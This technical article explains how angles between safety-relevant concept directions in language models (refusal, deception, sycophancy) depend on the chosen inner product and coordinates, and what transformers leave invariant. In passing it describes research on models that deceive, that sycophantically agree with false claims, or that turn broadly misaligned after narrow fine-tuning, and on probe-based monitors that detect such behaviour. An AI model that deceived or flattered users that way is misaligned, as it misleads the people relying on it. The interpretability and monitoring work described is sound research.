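# Angles between safety-relevant concept directions in language models, and how far they depend on the choice of inner product

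## Concept directions and the cosine between them

A concept direction is a vector that researchers use to represent a concept inside a neural network. In work on large language models, the concepts are often relevant to safety, such as refusal, harmfulness, honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers record a model's internal activity on suitable texts, compute one vector per concept, and compare the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. They tend to read a cosine near 0 as a sign that the model represents two concepts separately, and a cosine near 1 as a sign that the two are nearly the same.

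The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles in a vector space. A vector space has infinitely many possible inner products. The default is the dot product of the numbers the model stores. A different inner product can make perpendicular directions nearly parallel without any change to the model.

### The residual stream and how researchers find directions in it

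A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it carries a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing; each layer applies a linear map to the stream to get its input, computes a result, and adds it back through another linear map.

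In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 48 layers, the residual stream vector has 5,120 coordinates. An activation is the value of the residual stream vector at one reading point, meaning a particular layer and token position, either before or after the normalisation step that precedes each layer's computation.

The simplest way to get a direction is a difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples that lack some property from the average on examples that have it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, build a deception direction this way from 306 true facts. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction that calls the assistant honest and once after one that calls it deceptive. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or not, and record activations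 only on the remaining words, which are identical in both versions. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common and leaves the effect of the instruction, which the researchers hope is something like an intent to deceive.

The other common method is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier usually fitted by logistic regression, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, and its weight vector w is used as the direction.

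The two methods can give different directions even on the same data, as *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) illustrates. Suppose true and false statements differ along one direction, and statements also vary, regardless of their truth, along a second direction that is not perpendicular to the first. A classifier can separate true from false statements better by ignoring this irrelevant variation. To ignore it completely, its weight vector must be perpendicular to the second direction, which tilts it away from the first. With enough data, the irrelevant variation averages out of the difference in means, which then points along the first direction. Two papers that each report "the truth direction" of the same model may therefore be reporting different vectors only because they used different estimators.

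### Scoring, steering and projecting out

Researchers use a direction in three main ways, and only some of them involve an angle.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) study whether a model agrees when a user states an answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly when the user hasn't suggested an answer. They call agreement with a false claim sycophantic and agreement with a true claim genuine. They score each activation by its dot product with a difference-in-means direction and evaluate the scores by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the scores separate the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97, although the model's visible reply has the same form in both cases.

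Steering means adding a multiple of the direction w to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αw, and observing how the output changes. A positive α should produce more of the behaviour and a negative α less.

Projecting a direction v out of an activation h removes the part of h that lies along v, leaving h − (v'h / v'v)v, where v'h is the dot product of v and h. Several directions can be projected out at once. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a model on bad advice in a narrow field, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Projecting a small "persona" subspace out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0.0%, but the narrow bad-advice behaviour disappeared too. With a random subspace of the same dimension projected out instead, the rate was 27.5%.

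The vector that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering the model. On conversations labelled by how much is at stake, Bajwa and Poesio found that a logistic-regression probe was the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for the difference in means. The difference in means was better for steering, and at the strongest setting it shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement of the stakes about four times as far as the probe weights did. For sycophancy they found the reverse, with a difference in means best for detection and a set of probe weights best for steering.

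Adding a vector to an activation requires no notion of angle, and neither does applying a probe's fitted weights, which are a different kind of object from a vector one adds. Projecting out a direction does require one, because the projection of a point onto a line is the closest point on that line, and distances and angles both come from the inner product (Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, 2019, *Mathematics for Machine Learning*). The part of an activation h along a direction v therefore depends on the choice of inner product.

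### Inner products and cosines

An inner product takes two vectors and returns a number. In a space of finite dimension, every inner product has the form u'Mv, where M is a square matrix with two properties. It is symmetric, so that the order of u and v makes no difference. It is also positive definite: u'Mu is greater than zero for every vector u except the zero vector. Everything else follows from M:

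- the length of u is √(u'Mu);
- the cosine of the angle between u and v is u'Mv divided by the product of their lengths;
- u and v are orthogonal when u'Mv = 0.

Setting M to the identity matrix I gives the ordinary dot product u'v, with Euclidean lengths and angles, and the resulting cosine is the raw cosine. Papers on steering normally mean this by cosine similarity, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines it this way, with a dot product and Euclidean norms. Setting M to I assumes that all stored coordinates are equally important and perpendicular to one another, which could be a bad assumption about the model's activation space.

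### Distinct, orthogonal, shared

The weakest claim about two directions is that they are distinct, meaning not parallel. Zhao, Huang and colleagues make this claim about harmfulness and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, based largely on steering experiments. Orthogonality is a stronger claim and requires a cosine near 0. Vennemeyer and colleagues call flattering praise nearly orthogonal to both kinds of agreement because the cosines stay below 0.2 at every layer. Other papers claim that two concepts share a direction, meaning their cosine is near 1. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that a model's refusals share a direction whether it declines because it does not know the answer or because the request is unsafe.

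Son and colleagues' cosines range from 0.70 to 0.79 (roughly 37 to 46 degrees) across six models, each taken at the layer where the agreement is greatest. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal, finds typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 (53 to 66 degrees), and describes the directions as geometrically distinct. It is hard to say whether directions with a cosine of 0.65 would be called near or distinct. Both descriptions can apply to the same pair, since directions 40 degrees apart have a large component in common but are not parallel.

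Values near 0 also need a baseline, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal. With 5,120 coordinates, the raw cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this observation weakened earlier claims that unrelated concepts are orthogonal. For high values, pure chance is not always the right baseline. Nadaf measured how far three separately fine-tuned models had shifted in the same direction and obtained an index of 0.90. Nadaf compared this with the index for randomised versions of the same fine-tuning updates, which was 0.11, well above the chance level of 0.014.

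### Any angle is available

The more basic difficulty is that the choice of inner product can make the angle between two vectors anything strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, as long as the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that neither is a multiple of the other.

Two vectors in the plane show how. Let u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so in the Euclidean sense they are perpendicular. Now pick any number c strictly between −1 and 1, and let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 + c and 1 − c. Both entries are positive, so M is a legitimate inner product. Then

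u'Mv = (1 + c) − (1 − c) = 2c,

u'Mu = v'Mv = (1 + c) + (1 − c) = 2,

and the cosine is 2c / 2 = c. With c = 0.95 the two perpendicular vectors are 18 degrees apart. With c = −0.95 they are 162 degrees apart. Nothing exotic has happened: c = 0.95 amounts to stretching the first axis about six times as much as the second and then taking an ordinary dot product.

The general case works the same way. Let B be the matrix with columns u and v. Because the vectors are independent, B has an inverse, which sends u to (1, 0) and v to (0, 1). Let G be the matrix with rows (1, c) and (c, 1), which is positive definite whenever c lies strictly between −1 and 1, and set M = (B⁻¹)'GB⁻¹. Under M, both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c. In higher dimensions, we complete u and v to a basis and extend G with ones on the diagonal for the added vectors. No inner product gives independent vectors a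 cosine of exactly 1 or −1, because only parallel vectors have those cosines, and they have them under every inner product.

The construction also works for many vectors at once. If the 11 refusal directions above are linearly independent, one inner product makes all 55 pairs orthogonal, and another gives every pair a cosine of 0.99. So "orthogonal" and "shared" have no definite meaning until M is specified. Directions that are "distinct", in the literal sense of not parallel, remain so under every inner product, but this is uninformative because two vectors estimated from finite data are practically never exactly parallel.

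Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not build one particular geometry into the model. The training objective depends on the model's final activations and its output word vectors only through the probabilities they produce together. Transforming the activations and the word vectors in ways that offset each other leaves every probability unchanged but can change the dot products between concept vectors.

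A researcher can have a good reason to choose a particular M. For example, the inner product it defines may reflect how the activations vary, or how much a change in them alters the output. So not every M is equally good, and cosines are not worthless. But the fact that activations are stored in certain coordinates is a weak reason to use the standard dot product in those coordinates.

### Three questions to ask of a cosine

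The angle between two concept directions is well defined only if both vectors are in the same coordinate system, which is easy to get wrong when software rescales activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives an example. Its probes divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, which differs between models, so directions from two models end up in slightly different units. The paper therefore divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Compared with scaling each model by its own, this changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers that mattered, but this had to be checked by computing them both ways. Lee and colleagues go further, holding that a claim about linear representation is well defined only relative to a stated model, location, definition of the feature and dataset.

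The choice of M can determine whether the cosine between two probes predicts how well a probe trained on one task works on the other. For probes of truthfulness, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) cites a correlation of only 0.59 between the raw cosine and the AUROC across tasks, while weighting the inner product by the covariance of the data gave an almost perfect predictor. No single cosine can express a difference in transfer between the two directions, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. In Son and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy.

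Vennemeyer and colleagues state that geometric separation between two concept directions does not establish that the concepts work independently in the model, and they test for independence by steering. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model agree with more false claims and left genuine agreement and praise nearly unchanged, which is good evidence of independence. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, some pairs among the 11 refusal directions were close to orthogonal, yet steering along the different directions led to the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. Ablating directions, however, left several components of refusal in place, so steering and ablation together do not give a simple answer about independence in that model.

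## How steering vectors and probe weights change with the coordinates

Suppose we change coordinates by multiplying each of a model's activations by an invertible matrix A. This loses no information, since A⁻¹ undoes it. A displacement, such as a steering vector or a difference in means, is a difference between activations, v = h₂ − h₁. In the new coordinates it becomes Ah₂ − Ah₁ = Av. If we also add a constant vector to every activation, the constant cancels in the subtraction.

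Probe weights change by a different rule. A probe with weights w gives the activation h the score w'h, and the same probe must give Ah the same score in the new coordinates. Its new weights z must therefore satisfy z'Ah = w'h for every h, so A'z = w and z = (A⁻¹)'w, which papers often write as A⁻ᵀw. The probe's score for a displacement v also stays the same when v becomes Av, because z'Av = w'A⁻¹Av = w'v.

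Software stores steering vectors and probe weights as arrays of d numbers, where d is the width of the residual stream, so they look the same in code. But steering vectors are displacements, which belong to a vector space V, while probe weights belong to its dual space V*, the space of linear functions that map vectors in V to numbers.

The two rules coincide when A is a rotation or a reflection, because then (A⁻¹)' = A. When A multiplies everything by a positive factor s, displacements are multiplied by s and probe weights are divided by s, but the directions agree. Under most other matrices, including some in routine use, the two rules give different directions. For example, Bajwa and Poesio fit their logistic-regression probes on activations rescaled to unit variance. Returning to the stored coordinates means dividing probe weights by the standard deviations but multiplying displacements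 by them. For a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, the two results differ by a factor of 100.

### An example in the plane

Suppose two concepts have displacements (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two probes have the same arrays as weights. Let A have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that it adds the second coordinate to the first. Multiplying the displacements by A gives (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the probe weights by (A⁻¹)', which has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), gives (1, −1) and (0, 1).

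| | Old coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement for concept 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Displacement for concept 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between the displacements | 90° | 45° |
| Probe for concept 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for concept 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between the probes | 90° | 135° |

The scores do not change. Probe 1 still gives displacement 1 a score of 1 and displacement 2 a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and probe 2 still gives them 0 and 1. A monitor built on these probes would raise the same alarms in either coordinate system. But in the new coordinates, the raw cosine between the displacements is 0.71, which someone might read as showing that the concepts are related, while the raw cosine between the probes is −0.71, which someone might read as showing that they are opposed.

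The angle between the probes grows because the angle between the displacements shrinks. Probe 1 must still give displacement 2 a score of zero, so their arrays have to stay perpendicular. When displacement 2 turns towards displacement 1, probe 1 therefore has to turn away from probe 2. In the plane, if each probe gives its own concept a positive score and the other concept a score of zero, the angle between the probes and the angle between the displacements always add up to 180 degrees.

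Changing coordinates and then taking the ordinary dot product is equivalent to changing the inner product. The raw cosine between two displacements in the new coordinates equals their cosine in the old coordinates under the inner product with matrix M = A'A, which here has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). For probe weights, the matrix is M⁻¹.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts the quantities that interpretability papers report by the largest set of coordinate changes that preserves each one. The table below gives the paper's main entries and adds linear independence and probe scores.

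| Changes of coordinates | What they preserve |
|---|---|
| Every invertible linear map, with or without a shift | Linear independence of displacements, span, dimension, whether one subspace contains another, the scores w'v |
| Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | Angles, cosines, orthogonality, angles between subspaces, the leading principal subspace, which activations are nearest neighbours |
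| Only rotations and reflections | Lengths, distances, the size of an intervention |

The claim that two directions are distinct belongs in the first row, but it is almost uninformative for estimated vectors. The claim that they are orthogonal is informative, but it belongs in the second row and requires an inner product.

Some claims in the first row are true or false regardless of the coordinates, such as the claim that one concept's probe gives a score of zero to another concept's displacement. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that reading many concepts out of one activation depends on these cross-scores. In the paper, each concept has a representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the concept is present, and a probe vector, which reads the concept back. Reading works if each probe gives a score near 1 to its own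 concept's representation vector and near 0 to the others. The representation vectors don't have to be close to orthogonal.

Garg and colleagues start with a set of nearly orthogonal vectors, one per concept, and use each as both representation and probe. They then add a long vector a* to every representation vector and a different long vector b* to every probe. If a* and b* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to all the other vectors, the scores barely change. But the representation vectors of different concepts can now have cosines above 0.95 with one another, and so can the probes, while a concept's own representation vector and probe have a cosine below about 0.05. Garg and colleagues also prove that this arrangement cannot occur if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. These lengths are Euclidean, so whether a model meets that condition depends on its coordinates.

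### Probe weights as steering vectors

Researchers often add probe weights to activations, as Bajwa and Poesio do, or compute the cosine between probe weights and a steering vector. Yao and colleagues point out that both practices assume an inner product. They prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probe weights into a displacement gives consistent results in all coordinate systems, except the rule that always returns zero.

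A two-dimensional example shows why. Let w = (1, 0), so that the probe reads the first coordinate, and suppose the rule turns w into the displacement (p, q). Now change coordinates by sending (x, y) to (x, cx + ky), with k nonzero. The probe still reads the first coordinate, so its weights are still (1, 0) and the rule must return (p, q) again. But the original displacement is (p, cp + kq) in the new coordinates. These two results agree for every c and every nonzero k only if p and q are both zero.

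An inner product M converts probe weights w into a steering vector M⁻¹w. Adding the weights to an activation unchanged is the special case M = I. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a type mismatch that is harmless only if the geometry is Euclidean. For a model's final activations, they propose averaging the output word vectors using the probabilities the activation predicts. This average belongs to the dual space, as the probe weights do, so they add the weights to it and then find the activation that produces the new average.

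The size of the added vector is a separate problem. Even if all activations are scaled by the same factor s, a displacement should grow by a factor of s, while the probe weights shrink by the same factor. This leaves the cosine between them unchanged but alters the effect of adding the weights to the activations. Yao and colleagues note that an earlier method, inference-time intervention, partly solves this by normalising the direction and multiplying it by the standard deviation of the activations along it.

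The covariance matrix Σ of the activations can also convert probe weights w into a displacement. Σ becomes AΣA' in the new coordinates, so Σw changes as a displacement does. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) apply this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* to the Fisher discriminant, a probe whose weights are the difference in means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within each class. Multiplying those weights by the covariance of all the activations gives a vector that points the same way as the difference in means. The covariance-weighted cosine between probes, which *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses, is independent of the coordinates for the same reason.

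In practice, a probe and a difference in means for the same concept can point in very different directions. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using a family of directions that runs from a regularised Fisher discriminant to the difference in means. Directions near the best probe had a raw cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means. These cosines are no higher than those typically found between different categories of refusal in the work described earlier, even though both vectors here represent the same concept. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. In Gemma, the difference in means barely detected truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60, yet steering along it worked. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe steered only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference in means when both disturbed the model's predictions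 on neutral text equally.

Sadeghi and Becker also tested the two transformation rules by moving vectors between models. For each pair of models, they fitted linear maps in both directions between the activations on neutral text. They applied the forward map to steering vectors. The models differ in width, so the maps have no exact inverses, and for probe weights they used the transpose of the reverse map in place of (A⁻¹)'. They credit these rules to *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025).

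Under the correct rule for probes, probes carried into Gemma kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. Under the rule for steering vectors, they kept between −10 and 17%, close to guessing. Steering vectors carried out of Gemma had 62 to 81% of the effect of the target model's own vector under their own rule, and between −13 and 7% under the rule for probes.

The wrong rule did much less damage in some other pairs. Probes carried from Gemma into Llama and Qwen still kept 83 to 87%, so a researcher who tested only those pairs might not notice the mistake. Sadeghi and Becker also restricted the map to be orthogonal, which makes the two rules identical. In 10 of 12 cases, probes then did about as well as they had under the correct rule with the unrestricted map. These maps between models are approximate, unlike exact changes of coordinates within one model, but the results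 show that the choice of rule matters in practice.

### Stating a claim about directions in full

Yao and colleagues argue that a claim about a representation is incomplete until it specifies four things:

- the object, such as a displacement, a set of probe weights or a subspace;
- the equivalence group, meaning the changes of coordinates that leave us with what we count as the same representation;
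- the procedure that produces the object from activations;
- the predicate, which is the property the claim finally asserts.

Changing coordinates and then running the procedure must give the same object as running the procedure and then changing coordinates. The predicate must have the same truth value before and after the change. The group of coordinate changes must include at least those that the architecture allows without affecting the model's outputs.

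An analysis holds only under the coordinate changes that all of its steps allow. For example, a researcher might compute the directions for two concepts as differences in mean activations and claim that they are orthogonal. These differences are displacements, so every invertible linear map transforms them in the same way as the activations. Orthogonality is generally preserved only by rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, so the claim holds only up to those changes. If the researcher then steers with vectors of a fixed length, uniform scaling is also ruled out, because it changes the size of the activations relative to the steering vector.

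The method used to find a direction can also depend on the inner product. Principal component analysis returns a direction in the same space as a difference in means does, but it needs an inner product to rank directions by variance. Logistic regression usually penalizes the squared Euclidean length of the weights, so refitting a probe in new coordinates with the same penalty may produce a different probe, even though converting the original probe to those coordinates preserves its scores.

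One could object that all this only relabels assumptions researchers already know about, and the objection has some force because the underlying linear algebra is standard. Park, Choe and Veitch, for example, had stated their inner product openly. Critics of their work had argued that near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions and that whitening can induce it. Yao and colleagues reply that stating the geometry makes a vague dispute precise. With the assumptions written out, the disagreement is about which inner product supports the orthogonality claim. Sadeghi and Becker's wrong-rule results also show how badly an analysis can fail when it ignores the linear algebra.

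Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they regard an angle that depends on the parameterisation as a property of that one trained network. They argue that anyone making a more general claim has to show that the angle is stable across random seeds and training runs. They also concede that shrinking the group makes their conditions easy to satisfy, so they measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it holds.

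### Counting directions by repeated erasure

The choice of coordinates can also change the estimated number of dimensions a concept occupies. A common way to estimate this number is to fit a linear probe, project its weights out of the activations, and repeat on what remains until probes fail, counting the rounds. The paper that introduced the procedure described some attributes as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that this count can change under an invertible linear map.

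Their simplest case includes the map from the plane example above. Let S and N be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be the sign of S. With activations (S, N), the probe weights point along (1, 0). Projecting them out leaves only N, which carries no information about the label, so only one probe succeeds and the count is 1. The map turns the activations into (S + N, N) and the weights into (1, −1). Projecting out (1, −1) leaves the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. This component still predicts the label better than chance, so a second probe succeeds and the count is 2.

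The label depends on a single number in both cases. The extra round comes from treating probe weights as a displacement. In the new coordinates, changing S moves the activation along (1, 0). Subtracting S times (1, 0) from (S + N, N) gives (N, N), which erases the concept in one step. This method requires a probe to read S and a displacement to remove it, but no inner product.

The effect also appears with finite data and ordinary training. On 4,000 samples with a two-dimensional target, Jin and colleagues found that erasure stopped after one round in all 20 runs in the original coordinates. After moderately strong maps of the same kind, it continued for at least two rounds in all 20 runs, but after a weak map it still stopped after one. They also tested features from the video model V-JEPA2, labeled for whether a hand is touching an object. Before erasure, probes had an AUROC of 0.822 in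 every coordinate system. After ten rounds, newly trained probes averaged 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 after maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others. In a separate check, rotations and other orthogonal maps did not change the results.

The count of a concept's dimensions becomes consistent if the inner product used for the projections and any penalty on the probe both change with the coordinates. The exact covariance of the data changes in the required way automatically. In a simulation where the concept had two dimensions, covariance-based erasure returned 2 in every trial, while Euclidean erasure returned 8, the full dimension of the space, once the map stretched the axes unevenly enough. Jin and colleagues do not conclude that the covariance is the correct geometry for concepts, since any other inner product transformed by the same rule would also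 give a consistent count.

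## Which changes of coordinates leave a transformer's behaviour unchanged

Because angles depend on coordinates, a sceptic can argue that no cosine between concept directions says anything about what a model computes. The argument has three premises:

- If we multiply a model's activations by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read them, every output stays the same.
- Most invertible matrices change the angles between directions.
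- A quantity that differs between two sets of weights computing the same function is not a property of that function.

Yao and colleagues state the argument formally for any claim computed from activations. The plane example above shows that angles change, and the premise about functions is close to a definition. The premise about invertible matrices is doubtful because it requires the next part of the network to be able to undo the change. Its ability to do so depends on where in the network the activations are read.

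### Cain's experiments

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied the hidden activations of two small trained image classifiers by an invertible matrix D and the weights of the final linear layer by D⁻¹. All predictions stayed the same, and the logits changed only by rounding error, about 0.00001.

The raw cosines between pairs of activations did change, by an average of 0.133 in a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.050 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. About 16% of each activation's ten nearest neighbours also changed. Cain reports this change as roughly 28%, which is one minus the Jaccard overlap, the number of neighbours two lists share divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. An overlap of 0.72 means that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours were replaced.

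The effect depended on how unevenly D stretched the space. When D was a rotation, the cosines did not change. When D stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, the CIFAR-10 cosines changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour.

These cosines were between activations, not concept directions, and neither network was a transformer. In both, the activations fed directly into a linear classifier, whose weights can always absorb the inverse matrix. Cain acknowledges that residual connections and normalisation layers may restrict the choice of coordinates in larger models.

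### Reading points where angles are arbitrary

The table shows which linear changes each part of a transformer can absorb without any effect on its outputs.

| Reading point | Changes that preserve the outputs | Raw cosines preserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors in an attention head | Any invertible map | No |
| Queries and keys, no rotary embeddings | Any invertible map on queries, with the matching inverse on keys | No |
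| Queries and keys, rotary embeddings | Rotating and scaling each pair of coordinates separately | No |
| Hidden layer of a SwiGLU feed-forward block | Reordering neurons and rescaling each one | No |
| Final normalised activation | Any invertible map, with the matching inverse on the unembedding vectors | No |
| Residual stream read through RMSNorm | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | Yes |
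| Residual stream read through LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that leave the all-ones vector fixed, uniform scaling, and any stretching along the all-ones vector | Only after subtracting each vector's mean |

Cain's construction also applies directly to value vectors. An attention head passes a weighted average of the value vectors from different tokens to a linear map, which can undo any invertible matrix applied to those vectors.

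Queries and keys affect the model only through their dot product q'k, which determines how much one token attends to another. Multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix Λ and the keys by (Λ⁻¹)' leaves these dot products unchanged. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates. Yao and colleagues show that in these models, normally only maps that rotate and scale each pair separately preserve the dot products. Scaling the pairs by different amounts still changes the cosines between directions.

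This affects KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with one another. Yao and colleagues point out that it can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the mean squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other, which is the same in both versions. These changes of coordinates inside an attention head don't affect the residual stream, so they don't change the cosine between two directions found there.

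Angles are riskier to measure at the output of a normalisation layer than in the residual stream. The layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain, and linear maps then take the result as input. Doubling a gain and halving the weights that multiply that coordinate leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes the cosines between directions measured at that point. The sceptical argument therefore applies to a paper that takes its activations after the gains.

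### The unembedding and the softmax

The logit for a token is the dot product of the final normalised activation λ with that token's unembedding vector γ. Park and colleagues replace every γ with Aγ + β and every λ with (A⁻¹)'λ, where A is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and β adds the same amount to every logit for a given context. Adding a constant to every logit does not change the output of the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, so the probabilities stay the same even though the angles between concept vectors can change.

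A standard transformer can implement only some of these versions. Changing the final gains rescales each coordinate separately, and the whole residual stream can be rotated, as shown below. Most other choices of A need an extra matrix after the final normalisation. But rescaling alone is enough to change cosines. Park and colleagues conclude that choosing an inner product here requires a further principle, and they propose the causal inner product.

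*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, some linear properties hold either in every next-token predictor with the same output distribution or in none of them. For example, if the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest" in one of these predictors, then under those conditions the two differences are parallel in all of them.

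Park and colleagues assume that training depends only on the output probabilities. In practice, developers often add weight decay, which penalises large weights and so depends on the choice of coordinates. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked out the effect exactly for linear recommender models, which score an item for a user by a dot product. If the penalty applies only to the product of the model's two matrices, each dimension can be rescaled freely. In one special case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, only rotations are still allowed, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

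Replying in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) argues that the problem disappears if normalisation is part of the function being trained. Dividing a vector by its length does not commute with rescaling its coordinates unless every coordinate gets the same factor. Bouhsine is discussing models that compare normalised embeddings, but for the same reason, rescaling coordinates by different factors would change a transformer's behaviour in most of its residual stream.

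### Why RMSNorm allows only rotations and uniform scaling

Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use RMSNorm. At the input to each layer, RMSNorm divides the residual-stream activation h by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by its gain. The root mean square of h is its Euclidean length ‖h‖ divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates.

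We can fold the gains into the weights by multiplying each column of the next weight matrix by the matching gain. This leaves the residual stream unchanged and reduces the normalisation to N(h) = √d h/‖h‖. Let W be the matrix that stacks all the linear maps applied to N(h), gains included, and assume that Wh = 0 only when h = 0.

Now suppose we replace every residual activation h with Ah. For the layer to behave as before, there must be new weights Z with

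ZN(Ah) = WN(h) for every nonzero h.

Cancelling √d and rearranging gives

ZAh = r(h)Wh, where r(h) = ‖Ah‖/‖h‖.

The left side is linear in h, so for two independent vectors u and v, its value at u + v is the sum of its values at u and v:

r(u + v)(Wu + Wv) = r(u)Wu + r(v)Wv.

Since W maps no nonzero vector to zero, Wu and Wv are also linearly independent, so their coefficients must match. Therefore r(u) = r(u + v) = r(v), and r is the same number c for every vector. Then ‖Ah‖ = c‖h‖ for all h, so A is a rotation or reflection multiplied by c, and it preserves cosines.

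Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 2 is an example of a change that fails. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3), both of length 5, become (6, 4) and (8, 3), with lengths of about 7.2 and 8.5. After the layer divides by these lengths, halving the first coordinate restores both directions, but leaves the first vector at 69% of its proper length and the second at 59%. No fixed matrix can correct the lengths for every activation, because the error depends on the activation.

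Every rotation Q leaves the transformer's behaviour unchanged if we rotate the embeddings and everything the layers write to the stream, and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it. This works because N(Qh) = QN(h). Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and named it computational invariance. They used it to compress models by rotating the activations so that the least important directions lined up with coordinates they could delete. They removed up to 25% of Llama 2 70B's parameters and kept 99% of its original performance on a set of standard tasks.

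Uniform scaling leaves a transformer's behaviour unchanged because RMSNorm gives the same output for h and ch when c is positive, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows. Implementations add a tiny constant to the mean square to avoid division by zero, and this constant must be multiplied by c² for the invariance to be exact.

In an ordinary transformer, the same rotation has to apply at every layer, because residual connections add the layers' outputs together. To use a different rotation for each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into every residual connection.

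Any invertible linear change of coordinates x = Ah also leaves the function unchanged if extra matrices are inserted into the network, with A after every layer's output and A⁻¹ before every normalisation step. But the normalisation steps still divide by the Euclidean length of the original vector h. In the new coordinates, that length is the square root of x'(A⁻¹)'A⁻¹x, so the matrix (A⁻¹)'A⁻¹ represents the original inner product, and using it to compute cosines gives the original values.

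### Gains, LayerNorm and normalised outputs

*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay separate from the weights, the only rotations that leave the model's behaviour unchanged are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. This holds provided no two coordinates have identical gains throughout the network, and Sweeney found no such pair in five public models. Folding the gains into the weights makes the other rotations possible again. Angles in the residual stream stay the same in both cases, but individual coordinates can change. When Sweeney applied signed permutations to models and their steering vectors, the steering effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, but none of the ten largest coordinates kept its position.

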